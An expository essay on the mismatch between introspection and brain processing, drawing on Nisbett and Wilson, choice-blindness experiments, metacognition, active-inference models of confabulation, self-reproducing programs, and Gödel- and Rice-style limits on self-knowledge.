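# Computation, self-models and the mismatch between introspection and brain processing

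## The mismatch between introspection and brain processing

Introspection is how people form judgements about their own current mental states without observing their behaviour or brain from outside. Through it, they find thoughts, colours and feelings, and most would add a self that has them. Neuroscientists who study the same people find cells sending electrical and chemical signals in many places at once. Philosophers have argued for centuries about why the two descriptions differ so much and whether the difference reveals anything about what consciousness is. Two current explanations are that the brain is a kind of computer, and that it contains a simplified model of itself, which is what people describe when they describe their minds.

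Someone looking at a ripe tomato, if asked about the experience, will probably say that there is one object in front of them, that it is red and round, that they are the one seeing it, and that they see it all at once.

When someone looks at a tomato, light from it falls on two retinas, which receive slightly different images. Cells there turn the light into electrical signals, which nerve fibres carry onwards as spikes, pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. The signals do not all arrive together, and some of them conflict. The tomato's edge appears in a slightly different place in each eye's image, and a shadow changes the light from one side although the tomato still looks red all over. *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 1995) describes how the brain has to combine information about colour and shape from different visual pathways, a step that neuroscientists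 call binding. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had proposed in 1990 that the groups of neurons concerned do this by oscillating in step, between about 35 and 75 times a second. Whether or not they were right, the person looking at the tomato does not notice its colour and shape being combined.

### Missing detail, false reports and a difference in character

It helps to split this mismatch into three parts, because people often offer an explanation of one as if it covered the rest.

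The most obvious mismatch is that introspection leaves out detail. Someone looking at a tomato cannot say which cells responded to its edge, how long the signal took or how the colour got attached to the shape. Similarly, a listener hears words but has no access to the processing that picks out the separate speech sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives early vision and the detection of speech sounds as standard cases of mental processes that introspection cannot reach, and says no major philosopher today thinks it reaches everything in the mind.

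With false reports, the person has an answer but it is wrong. In the 1970s the psychologist Richard Nisbett and his co-workers asked shoppers why they had picked a pair of stockings. The position of the stockings had influenced the choice, but the shoppers seemed not to know this and denied it when the researchers suggested it. In studies of this sort, people's explanations of their own behaviour closely matched the guesses of outsiders, so Nisbett and Timothy Wilson concluded that people work out their own motives from general ideas about why people act as they do. That evidence is still disputed. Nisbett and Wilson also limited their claim to the causes of behaviour and attitudes, and thought that people could know their current sensations with near certainty. The stocking study therefore gives little reason to think that the person at the table is wrong about the red.

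Experience does not seem to be neural activity at all, not even neural activity seen dimly. In 1989 Colin McGinn asked how "technicolour phenomenology" can come from "soggy grey matter", a question McLaughlin quotes in *On the Problem of Consciousness*. Chalmers makes the contrast more exact in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*. A patch of red can look perfectly uniform, while anything built up from the brain's many small parts should, it seems, be an enormous jagged array. Chalmers raises this as a difficulty for panpsychists, who hold that basic physical things have experiences, but the contrast arises for other views too.

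Comparing the mismatch between introspection and brain processing to a lake, which looks smooth though it consists of molecules, doesn't show that the mismatch is only a matter of scale. The lake isn't mysterious because we can explain its smoothness by how it looks to a viewer. In the case of red, how things look to a viewer is what needs explaining.

An explanation of one part of the mismatch need not explain the others. A car's fuel gauge leaves out nearly everything about the car, but that doesn't make it wrong or give anyone the impression that petrol is immaterial. Inventing a reason for buying stockings doesn't make the real motive seem non-physical either. Suppose surgeons could give the person at the table a perfect inner readout of every spike in their visual system. No detail would be missing and their reports about vision could all be true, but it is far from obvious that the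 red would stop seeming different from the list of spikes.

The missing detail and the difference in character may still be linked. In 1968 the philosopher David Armstrong suggested a link, using a stage trick. A magician puts a black cloth over a woman's head in front of a black backdrop. The audience doesn't see her head and gets the impression of seeing that she has no head. Armstrong thought that people similarly go from not being aware that experience is physical to having the impression that it is not physical. This is a good candidate for part of the explanation, but drivers don't make the same mistake with fuel gauges. Something more has to explain why people make it about their own minds, and why the impression survives once they have spotted the mistake.

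### Definitions

The Stanford Encyclopedia lists three conditions that nearly all philosophers accept for introspection. The process must aim at judgements about mental states, about the subject's own states only, and about states that are present or only just past. Philosophers disagree about whether introspection must also be direct, whether it must detect a state that was already there, and whether it takes effort. If introspection must be direct, the shoppers made an inference about themselves and mistook it for introspection, rather than introspecting badly.

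Cognitive scientists tend to define introspection differently. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, defines it as the explicit part of the mind's self-monitoring, whose results the subject can express in words or otherwise. Sackur also gives a rule for deciding when a report is false. If a person's account of a mental process conflicts with the best model built from behavioural and neural evidence, scientists accept the model and treat the conflict as a finding about introspection. The rule works well for reports about causes and processes, but it is much less clear whether it works for reports about how an experience feels, since it is hard to say what outside evidence would show that a tomato did not look red to someone.

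Being aware of a tomato means noticing it in a way that lets one act on it or talk about it. Awareness of awareness means being aware that one is aware of something. A cook busy slicing a tomato is aware of it, but may go several minutes without being aware of seeing it until somebody asks.

A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like, from the inside, to be in it. The phrase "something it is like" comes from Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay on bats. Chalmers recommends using "consciousness" for this and "awareness" for abilities such as noticing and reporting, because writers who use one word for both tend to promise to explain consciousness but explain awareness instead.

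A representation is a state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. A model is a representation whose parts are related to one another in roughly the way the parts of its object are, so a user can work out from the model what the object will do. A self-model is a representation of a system's own states or activity that is inside the system and used by it. For example, a phone's running estimate of its battery charge is a self-model, because the phone dims its screen when the estimate gets low. A circuit diagram printed inside the phone's case is not a self-model, because the phone doesn't use it. A self-model can be extremely crude and can cover only one feature of the system.

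Computation is a physical process whose states and transitions follow the structure of a formal procedure, a set of exact rules for getting from one configuration of symbols to the next. Suppose f assigns a configuration to each of a device's physical states. The device carries out the procedure if, whenever it passes from state s to state s′, the rules lead from f(s) to f(s′). This condition doesn't require self-representation, and a simple pocket calculator meets it for addition without representing itself.

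### The hard problem and the meta-problem

The hard problem is to explain why experience accompanies physical processes. Once biologists have explained how DNA stores and passes on hereditary information, they have explained the gene. But according to Chalmers, a scientist who has explained how a brain discriminates, integrates and reports information can still ask, without confusion, why experience accompanies these processes.

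The meta-problem is to explain why people judge and say that there is a hard problem. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers counts the meta-problem among the "easy" problems, which scientists can solve by finding the right neural or computational mechanism, because judging and saying are things people do. "Easy" is relative, since in 1995 he guessed that working out the details of these problems would take a century or two.

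Missing detail and false reports raise only easy problems, about which information reaches the processes behind speech and how accurate it is by then. The difference in character raises both an easy problem and the hard one. People's tendency to judge experience to be unlike neural activity is a fact about human behaviour, so explaining it is part of the meta-problem, which is an easy problem. Whether that judgement is correct is a question for the hard problem. Illusionists expect an answer to the meta-problem to dissolve the hard problem, but Chalmers does not.

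Chalmers assumes that the judgement is strong and widespread, but admits that this is largely untested. Most psychological research on "intuitive dualism" is about whether people think a self could move between bodies or survive death, which is a different matter. More relevantly, Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo found that people consider phenomena tied to subjective experience relatively hard for science to explain. But some people, including some philosophers, feel no puzzle, or say they don't, and a full answer to the meta-problem has to account for them too.

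### Comte, Ryle and the mind as its own observer

Philosophers doubted that a mind could observe itself long before anyone could record from single neurons. Auguste Comte, the French founder of positivism, thought it could not. *The Positive Philosophy of Auguste Comte*, Harriet Martineau's English version of his lectures, argues that the observing organ must be different from the observed one. A man can observe his passions to some extent, because reason and emotion have different seats in the brain, although strong emotion disturbs the observer. But when the intellect examines its own workings, "the observing and observed organ are here the same". It would have to pause in order to observe, and then there would be nothing left to observe. As evidence, Comte claimed that after two thousand years of introspection, psychologists had not established a single proposition that they all accepted.

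John Stuart Mill replied to Comte that people can study a thought through memory, just after it has happened. William James, who quotes both men in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), sided mostly with Mill but agreed with Comte that no mental state is its own object while it is going on. Someone who says "I feel tired" is by then in the state of saying so, which has already lessened the tiredness. James concluded that introspection is difficult and fallible, like any other observation, and that its reports must likewise be checked against everything else known about the matter.

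Comte's premise that the intellect is one organ now looks wrong. Sackur cites work that ties the monitoring of one's own decisions to a particular region at the front of the brain, and if one part can monitor another, the intellect need not pause to observe itself. Comte's complaint about the results of introspection has held up better. Early experimental psychologists made introspection their main method but could not settle questions such as whether there are thoughts without sensory imagery, with each side citing its own introspection against the other's. The method had collapsed by the 1920s.

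Dividing the mind into separate parts answers Comte but raises the difficulty again, because one can then ask what monitors the monitor. Ryle took up this version in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued that commenting on what one is doing is a further act, which the comment itself does not cover. A diarist can record everything that happened today except the writing of the last entry. Ryle also imagines a singing-master who tries to parody every word he utters, including the words of the parody. He never gets past the start of the song, because there is always one more noise to mimic.

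Ryle thought this explained why the self seems to slip away when one tries to catch it. He wrote of the person hunting for their own "I" that "His quarry was the hunter". He saw nothing occult in this. A person's comments on themselves miss only their latest act, and their next comment can be about that act. Other people can describe it without trouble, just as they can point at a finger that cannot point at itself.

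Ryle probably overstated the rule. A person who silently says "I am now speaking to myself" makes a true comment that covers itself, though it conveys almost nothing about how the thought came about. It is safer to say that an act of self-description can include itself but will leave most of itself out, which makes Ryle's point a special case of missing detail. His point does not explain the difference in character, since a missing last entry does not change what a diary seems to be made of.

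Battaglia, Servajean and Friston, in *The paradox of the self-studying brain* (2025), have since restated the old puzzle for neuroscience.

### What computation and self-modelling would have to explain

An explanation based on computation or self-models must account specifically for each part of the mismatch. Saying only that the brain computes, or that it models itself, does not yet explain any of it.

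| | Computation | Self-modelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing detail | Which intermediate results never reach the processes behind speech, and why the procedure runs that way | What the model omits, and why a brain would get by with a simplified one |
| False reports | How a procedure can produce a confident explanation without information about the real cause | Where the model departs from the activity it represents, and so which mistakes people should make |
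| Difference in character | Why a system that computes would judge that its experiences are something other than computations | Why the model presents experience as non-neural, when it could simply be silent about neurons |

The computational and self-model explanations of the mismatch overlap. If brains have self-models, they presumably build and use them by computing, so someone who favours the self-model explanation usually claims that the mismatch comes specifically from the computations that represent the brain itself. One way to test this claim is to ask how much of the mismatch would appear in a system that computes but has no self-model. Missing detail surely would, since a calculator displays its answer but none of its working.

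Awareness of awareness seems to favour self-modelling, because being aware that one sees is close to representing one's own seeing. But a phone represents its own battery level, and few people would call it aware of anything. Defenders of self-models have to explain which further features make a system aware, and what stops the series of monitors in Ryle's singing-master example. Defenders of computation without self-models have to explain how a system could be aware that it sees if nothing in it represents its seeing.

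An account that met all of these demands would explain why people say what they say about their minds. To solve the hard problem as well, it would need another premise, either that explaining the reports leaves nothing else to explain, or that the mechanism that produces the reports also produces the experience. Neither computation nor self-modelling supplies that premise by itself, so anyone who relies on it has to defend it separately.

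## How much of its own processing a person can report

The size of the mismatch depends on what people try to report. Someone who has just picked one of two photographs can describe the content of a mental state (how the picture looks to them), their confidence that they picked well, and the process that led to the choice (their reason for picking it). Most of the famous evidence against introspection concerns process, partly because reports about process are the easiest to check. An experimenter can control what influences a choice and compare that influence with the reason people give, but can't control in the same way how a photograph looks to someone.

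### Reasons that experiments rule out

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson reviewed many experiments of this kind and added several of their own. In one, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason.

In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs, some of which the experimenters had picked to steer later answers. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, made students more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the frequency of the target answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. When asked directly, about a third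 agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers, but these reports didn't match the cues' real influence. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number the cue had probably affected.

Norman Maier's 1931 experiment, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, gives a similar result for problem-solving. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When someone got stuck, he walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had established was no help. They all credited the twirling and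 denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that the people in all these studies were judging which things around them would plausibly lead to such a choice. Knit and sheerness are plausible reasons for liking a pair of stockings, but their position on the table isn't. Outsiders can make the same judgement from a description of the experiment.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report shows awareness of a cause only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who has a general description of the situation. Even a correct report can fail this test. For example, a stockbroker who rightly claims to give a lot of weight to a firm's growth may only be remembering their training.

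Nisbett and Nancy Bellows applied the standard in an experiment. Women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers accurately reported what had influenced their ratings of her intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to matter. They were poor at identifying what had influenced their other ratings, as were outsiders who had never seen the file.

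These studies have weaknesses. Critics objected to the statistics in several of them, and one reanalysis of the job-applicant data found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own processes. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that a cue can matter without being the main cause. In the detergent study, for example, if 20 students in 100 say "Tide" and 10 would have said it anyway, the word pairs account for about half of the 20 answers. Nobody can tell which half, so a student who says "my mother uses it" may be right.

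*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics wrongly test introspection on the psychological causes of deciding, when its proper target is the process of deciding itself. On this view, the shoppers' mistakes were failures of reasoning or memory. That seems fair as a point about definitions, but it gives up what people usually want from introspection, which is to know why they did something.

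In the 1980s, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson that verbal reports are good evidence when people voice what they are already attending to, as when someone multiplying 36 by 24 says aloud "four thirty-sixes, 144". Reports get worse when people have to recall their thoughts later, and worse still when they have to come up with an explanation. Later tests found that people reporting from memory forgot and invented a good deal. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's questions fall outside Ericsson and Simon's conditions, so the two positions conflict less than they first appear to.

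Even a report that meets these conditions gives intermediate results but not the operations that produced them. Nisbett and Wilson mention an acquaintance who claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. This doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname.

Adam Morris and colleagues recently found good evidence that people can sometimes report roughly how much something influenced them. Their participants made many choices between options that differed on several attributes. The researchers fitted a computational model to each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each attribute. These estimates agreed fairly well with the weights people reported. But the attributes in such a task are obvious things to consider, unlike an item's position on a table.

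### Split brains and swapped photographs

To show that a particular person is wrong about why they did something, an experimenter has to know what caused the action. This was possible with split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. The left half, which controls speech in most people, receives visual information from the right side of the scene.

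In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a split-brain patient a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. Asked to choose related pictures, the patient picked a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. The shovel went with the snow, but the left half of the brain, which controls speech, had not seen the snow. The patient said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga came to believe that the left half contains an "interpreter" that makes up such accounts all the time. The case shows that a brain can produce a fluent reason without information about the cause. It is weaker evidence about what happens when that information is available, as it may well be in people whose hemispheres are still connected.

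Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tried something similar on people with intact brains. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After six of these choices, the experimenter slid a photograph across the table and asked why they had chosen it. Three of those times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph they had not chosen.

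People noticed the swap immediately in 46 of the 354 trials in which the faces were switched, or 13%. Including swaps noticed only in hindsight raises the figure to at most 26%. The similarity of the two faces made no significant difference. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but even then, and with dissimilar faces, they immediately caught no more than 27%.

Johansson and Hall's team called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness". Three raters, who did not know which reports followed a swap, judged those reports to be as certain, detailed and emotional as the others. Some people gave reasons that fit only the face they had not chosen, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that fit only their original choice, such as a smile when the face in front of them was solemn, so some trace of the real choice had survived.

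The effect also occurs with things other than faces. In a study reported in *Choice Blindness* (2006), a Lund University dissertation, researchers secretly switched jams and teas that supermarket shoppers had just chosen between, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which had attracted many citations but no research programme.

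That paper was a reply to James Moore and Patrick Haggard, who had suggested that people might notice a swap and keep quiet about it. In December 2025, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues reported strong evidence in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that many do. They ran the task on a computer with 41 people, using colour photographs and eight swaps each. People spoke up about 185 of the 328 swaps (56%). When the researchers then explained the trick and asked which pairs they had swapped, people correctly identified 277 (84%), with few false alarms. Ten people had not mentioned any swap during the experiment, yet they identified nearly seven of their eight on average. Nine of those ten said they had taken the wrong pictures to be part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them anyway.

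The memory test alone doesn't prove that people noticed the swaps at the time. Someone could look at a pair again, prefer the lake to the forest, remember having to explain the forest, and only then realize there had been a swap. Pupil size is better evidence because it can reveal surprise as it happens. Pupils widened more on swapped trials, whether or not people reported the swap. Still, a brain could register a mismatch without the person becoming aware of it.

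The 13% figure probably greatly understates how often people notice, but reluctance to speak up doesn't seem to explain all of the blindness. Gabriel Vogel found in a doctoral thesis that people still missed false feedback even when told to look for it.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, asked whether better questioning would help. They repeated the face experiment with 30 people. After one of the three swaps, the experimenter handed back the photograph face down and began an interview lasting 17 to 45 minutes. The interviewer avoided the word "why" and led the person back to the moment of choosing by asking, for example, what they had looked at first and what had happened next. People detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) with the interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without it. The share they detected as soon as they saw the photograph also rose,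 from 10% to 32%.

The effect is large, but the study was small and the interviewer knew about every swap. It is also unclear what the effect shows, because detecting a swap requires remembering which face one chose. Spending half an hour recalling that face should help with this, whether or not it gives any access to what made the face attractive. The interviews produced much richer descriptions of choosing, such as zooming in on a mouth or imagining how the woman would react to a greeting, but the experiment could not test whether those steps drove the choice.

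In *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, the psychologist Nick Chater goes much further than the Lund group. He takes choice blindness to show that there are no stable beliefs and desires inside us to observe, and that the mind makes up its reasons whenever someone asks for them. The evidence doesn't support this, since some of the original participants described the face they had really chosen, and most of Grassi's participants could say afterwards which pictures they had not chosen.

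### Confidence

People may know whether an answer is likely to be right without knowing how they reached it. Psychologists call the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones metacognitive sensitivity. Suppose Ana and Ben each look at 100 faint patterns, say whether each one tilts left or right, and say after each answer whether they are sure. Both get 70 right.

| | Sure, when right | Sure, when wrong |
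| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 56 of 70 (80%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Ben | 35 of 70 (50%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Ana's confidence is quite a good guide to her accuracy, while Ben's is useless. One way to score them is to pair a random right answer with a random wrong one and measure how often the person was more confident in the right one, counting ties as half. Ana is sure of 80% of her right answers and unsure of 80% of her wrong ones, so she is more confident in the right answer in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of pairs. She gives both answers the same rating in another 0.32, so her score is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Ben is sure half the time whether he is right or wrong, so his score is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, the score expected by chance. Someone who was sure every time would also score 0.50, because high confidence alone does not raise the score.

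A score for how well a person's confidence tracks their accuracy tends to rise when the task gets easier, even if the person is no better at monitoring themselves. To correct for this, Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau worked out what the score would be if the person's confidence used all the evidence behind their answers, and compared their actual score with that.

Metacognitive sensitivity shows that information about how reliable a state is reaches the person's reports, but not how it gets there. Ana might be sensing the strength of the signal in her visual system, or she might just have noticed that her wrong answers took longer, which an observer could also have found by timing her. Cortese and Kawato (2024), in *The cognitive reality monitoring network and theories of consciousness*, propose that circuits at the front of the brain monitor the accuracy of mental states. The score also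 doesn't measure what the patterns were like for her to see, since a spam filter that attaches accurate probabilities to its decisions would score well too.

Confidence can be a decent guide to whether an answer is right but a poor guide to whether the person's explanation for it is. Grassi and colleagues found that people were more likely to report a swap when they had been confident in their original choice. But in the Lund experiment, people sounded just as certain when explaining choices they had never made as when explaining their real ones.

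### The content of current experience

In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Kozuch and Nichols separate the question of what kinds of mental events introspection reaches from the question of whether it always succeeds with those it reaches. The stocking study is about the first question. Nisbett and Wilson thought introspection hardly ever failed with current sensations, but the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel disputes this.

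One of Schwitzgebel's cases concerns the edges of vision. Many people say they see the whole scene in front of them clearly, apart perhaps from the far edges. But if they stare straight ahead and slowly bring in a playing card from one side without having looked at it, they will usually find that it has to come surprisingly close to the centre before they can identify it. Another case is mental imagery. People who picture the front of their house often can't say how much of it is in the image at once, or how sharp its edges are. In a third case, a husband whose wife tells him he is angry denies it, even after looking inward, and may still be wrong.

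He argues that these are large, simple features of experience, and that people judge them calmly, with as much time as they want, so they would get them right if introspection were reliable. But people hesitate, change their minds and contradict one another, and they cannot all be right. He concludes that introspection is unreliable even about current experience.

The weakest step in Schwitzgebel's argument is the inference from disagreement to error. Two people who describe their imagery differently might have different imagery. He answers that such a difference should affect what people can do, and that ratings of how vivid an image is predict performance on imagery tasks rather badly. That is reasonable, although a vivid image might not help much with a task.

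Another reply is that the person at the table may be describing what they could see if they moved their eyes, which is a clear scene. In that case they have misunderstood the question but are not wrong about how things look. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt thinks much of the trouble comes from asking people to generalise. His participants carry a beeper that goes off at random, note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and go over it with a trained interviewer. He argues that people can describe single moments accurately even if their general claims about their minds are poor.

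Defenders of introspection can also point out that the cases were chosen for their difficulty. None of them shows that a person can be wrong about whether the middle of the tomato looks red or whether their toothache hurts. At most, the cases probably show that people are reliable about simple contents they are attending to, and much less reliable about the general character of their experience. Even this is hard to confirm, since there is no outside measurement of an experience to compare with the report.

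### Explanation as inference

If people don't read off the causes of their actions, they need some other way to explain them. Parr and Pezzulo (2021), in *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, built a computer model of one. Their simulated agent explains its own actions as a scientist would explain any event. It starts with a set of possible explanations, works out what each would lead it to expect, and settles on the one that best fits the evidence. They suggest that "insight is confabulation" that evidence holds in check to a greater or lesser extent, where confabulation means sincerely giving an account of oneself that one has constructed rather than read off from the real cause.

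In its simplest form, the quantity that the agent minimises is

F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E_Q[ln P(o | s)]

Here s stands for the possible explanations, o for the evidence, P(s) for how plausible the agent found each explanation beforehand, and Q(s) for how plausible it finds each one afterwards. D measures how far Q has moved from P, and E_Q is an average weighted by Q. The first term penalises the agent for moving away from what it expected, and the second for favouring explanations that make the evidence unlikely.

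Suppose the agent has moved towards a signpost. The two explanations, that it did not know where a reward was and that it did, are equally plausible beforehand. If an agent that did not know would go to the signpost 90% of the time and one that knew would go 10% of the time, F is lowest when the agent gives the first explanation a probability of 0.9.

Without evidence, P(o | s) is the same for every explanation, so the second term is constant whatever Q is, and F is lowest when Q equals P. The agent's explanation then repeats what it would have expected anyway. The procedure is still working normally, and it can produce as fluent an answer as it would with evidence.

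Parr and Pezzulo simulated an agent that moves through a maze and answers questions about its moves. The simulation works on two timescales, a faster one for moving and using words and a slower one for keeping track of what has happened so far. The maze has a reward in its left or right arm and a cue in a third arm that indicates which. The agent went to the cue, then to the right arm, where it found the reward. When the researchers asked about its first move, it answered that it had not known where the reward was and had explored. Asked about the second, it answered that it had known and had gone to get the reward.

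An agent that had never been through the maze was then asked the question. Its first answer made no sense, because it reported both that it had not known where the reward was and that it had gone straight to it. When asked again, the agent could use its first answer as evidence, and it gave a consistent story in which it had guessed wrong.

The model offers an explanation of the human cases. The speaking half of the split-brain patient's brain had no evidence about the snow, so it chose an explanation that fitted the shovel and the chicken. The people with swapped photographs had misleading evidence. The stocking shoppers had good evidence but weren't considering position as an explanation. The model also implies that people find an explanation more believable once they have given it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, tested whether people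 who accept a swapped face later prefer it, and Grassi and colleagues list this work among reports that they do.

This is still far from showing that people work this way. Parr and Pezzulo tested the model only on simulated agents, and they wrote its list of possible explanations by hand. For the agent that had been through the maze, the list included the true explanation from the start. The agent also had no special access to its own past ignorance. It inferred from its visit to the cue that it had not known where the reward was, and an onlooker could have inferred the same. If Morris and colleagues are right that people can report the weights behind their choices, the model probably needs some private evidence too, such as a memory of what the person was attending to.

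*The active construction of past episodes* (Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, 2026) has since extended this approach to how people rebuild and communicate memories of events. *Constrained confabulation* (Parr and Manohar, 2025), a comment on Battaglia, Servajean and Friston's paper about the self-studying brain, also takes up the idea.

The experiments document a lot of missing detail and a fair number of false reports, but they hardly bear on the apparent difference in character between experience and brain activity. None of them asked people whether their preferences seemed to be brain activity, and the simulated agent had no words for what its beliefs consisted of. Schwitzgebel's cases come closest, because he thinks people are bad at making general claims about their experience, and the judgement that experience does not seem neural is such a claim. The playing-card demonstration convinces most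 people that they don't see everything clearly, but nobody has found a similar demonstration that makes red seem like neurons firing.

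## Why no system can have a complete and tested account of itself

A popular argument holds that a brain could never contain a complete model of itself. The reasoning is that a model has to be smaller than what it represents, and that a complete model inside the brain would also have to include a model of itself, which would include another, and so on without end. If this were right, lack of room would be enough to explain why people's accounts of themselves leave out most of what their brains do.

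Computer programs provide a counterexample. A program can print its own source code, the complete text its programmer wrote, without looking that text up anywhere. This one is in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The first half of the program stores the text between the quotation marks as s. The second half inserts a copy of s into s and prints the result. In the stored text, `%r` marks the place for the insertion and puts quotation marks around it, and `%%` prints as a single percent sign. The program therefore prints `s = `, then the stored text in quotation marks, then `; print(s % s)`, which is the whole program, character for character.

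The program has 41 characters, and the stored text has only 21. The stored text doesn't contain a copy of itself, only a mark where the copy should go, so no endless series of models arises. The program uses the text twice, as a pattern and as the text inserted into that pattern. The same trick works in English, where following this instruction reproduces it: Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

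In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, the recursion theorem. Logicians give every program a number that encodes its text. Write φₑ(x) for the output of program number e on input x, and let ψ be any procedure that takes a program's number and some further input. Kleene's theorem is that there is a program e such that

φₑ(x) = ψ(e, x) for every x.

So for any computation on a program's text, some program performs that computation on its own text. For example, one program could count the letters in its own text, and another could search its own text for mistakes.

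The proof uses the s-m-n theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* sets out. Given a program with two inputs, one can mechanically build a program in which the first input is fixed. Write fix(n, y) for program n with its first input fixed at y. Now let n be the program that takes y and x and computes ψ(fix(y, y), x), and let e be fix(n, n). Running e on x is the same as running n on the inputs n and x, which gives ψ(fix(n, n), x) = ψ(e, x). Here n receives its own number, just as s receives s in the Python program.

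The popular argument does work against a self-model that keeps an up-to-date record of the system's entire state. Suppose a machine has 8 bits of memory and uses 3 of them for the record. The memory can be in 256 states and the record in only 8, so on average 32 states share each record. The self-printing program avoids this problem because its text never changes and one half of it largely repeats the other. A brain's activity changes all the time, so no part of the brain could keep a full record of it. But nothing so far rules out a brain that contains a full description of how it works.

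### What a program's text leaves undecided

A system with a complete description of itself might still be unable to predict what it will do. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as always giving an answer or adding correctly. It shows that no single mechanical method can decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

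Suppose a method could always tell from a program's text whether the program would print 0. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that there is a program that obtains its own text, applies the method to it, and prints 1 if the method predicts 0 and 0 if it doesn't. The method is wrong about this program because the program can use its own text to get the prediction and then do the opposite, so no such method can exist.

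The Stanford Encyclopedia's proof for every such property starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing had shown that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop. Suppose that programs that never stop on any input lack the property, and that some program A has it. (If programs that never stop do have the property, the same argument works for its opposite.) For any program x, we can build a new program that first runs x on x's own number and, if that run stops, behaves like A. The new program has the property exactly when x's run stops, so a method for detecting the property would solve the halting problem.

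Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can still work out what a particular program does, as the explanation of the Python example shows. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so an observer could run it until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state and began to repeat itself. This is infeasible even with 300 bits of memory, which allow about 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Brains are finite too, so strictly speaking the obstacle to predicting one from a full description is the enormous amount of work required, not Rice's theorem.

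### Gödel's theorem and the claim that minds are not machines

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved two incompleteness theorems about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. If a formal system includes ordinary arithmetic and never proves a contradiction, it cannot prove every true sentence of arithmetic, and it cannot prove its own consistency. In 1961 J. R. Lucas concluded that minds are not machines, arguing that for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, people can see the truth of a sentence that the machine cannot prove. If Lucas were right, the human mind would not be a computer, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. Roger Penrose has defended similar arguments since 1989.

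The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* reports a wide consensus that these arguments fail. The standard reply, from Hilary Putnam, is that Gödel's sentence is true only if the system is consistent. To do what Lucas describes, people would have to be able to tell whether any given machine is consistent. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019) explains that no mechanical method can do this for all machines, and there is little reason to think that people can. The paper also gives a result from Stanisław Krajewski. Suppose a mechanical rule supplies, for each consistent machine, a sentence which that machine doesn't produce. Then the rule's answers, taken together, contradict one another. If they didn't, some consistent machine would produce exactly those answers, and the rule would have to supply a sentence for that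 machine that isn't among the rule's answers. So anyone who turned Lucas's argument into a mechanical rule would contradict themselves. Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that nobody could ever solve.

In 1967 Paul Benacerraf suggested that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one. Logicians have since made this idea precise for idealised machines that derive every consequence of what they know and can reason about their own knowledge. Such a machine is truthful if everything it knows is true. Reinhardt showed that a truthful machine that knows it is truthful cannot also know which program it is, and Carlson showed that it can still know that it is some program or other. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, used Kleene's theorem to construct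 a truthful machine that knows exactly which program it is but doesn't know that it is truthful.

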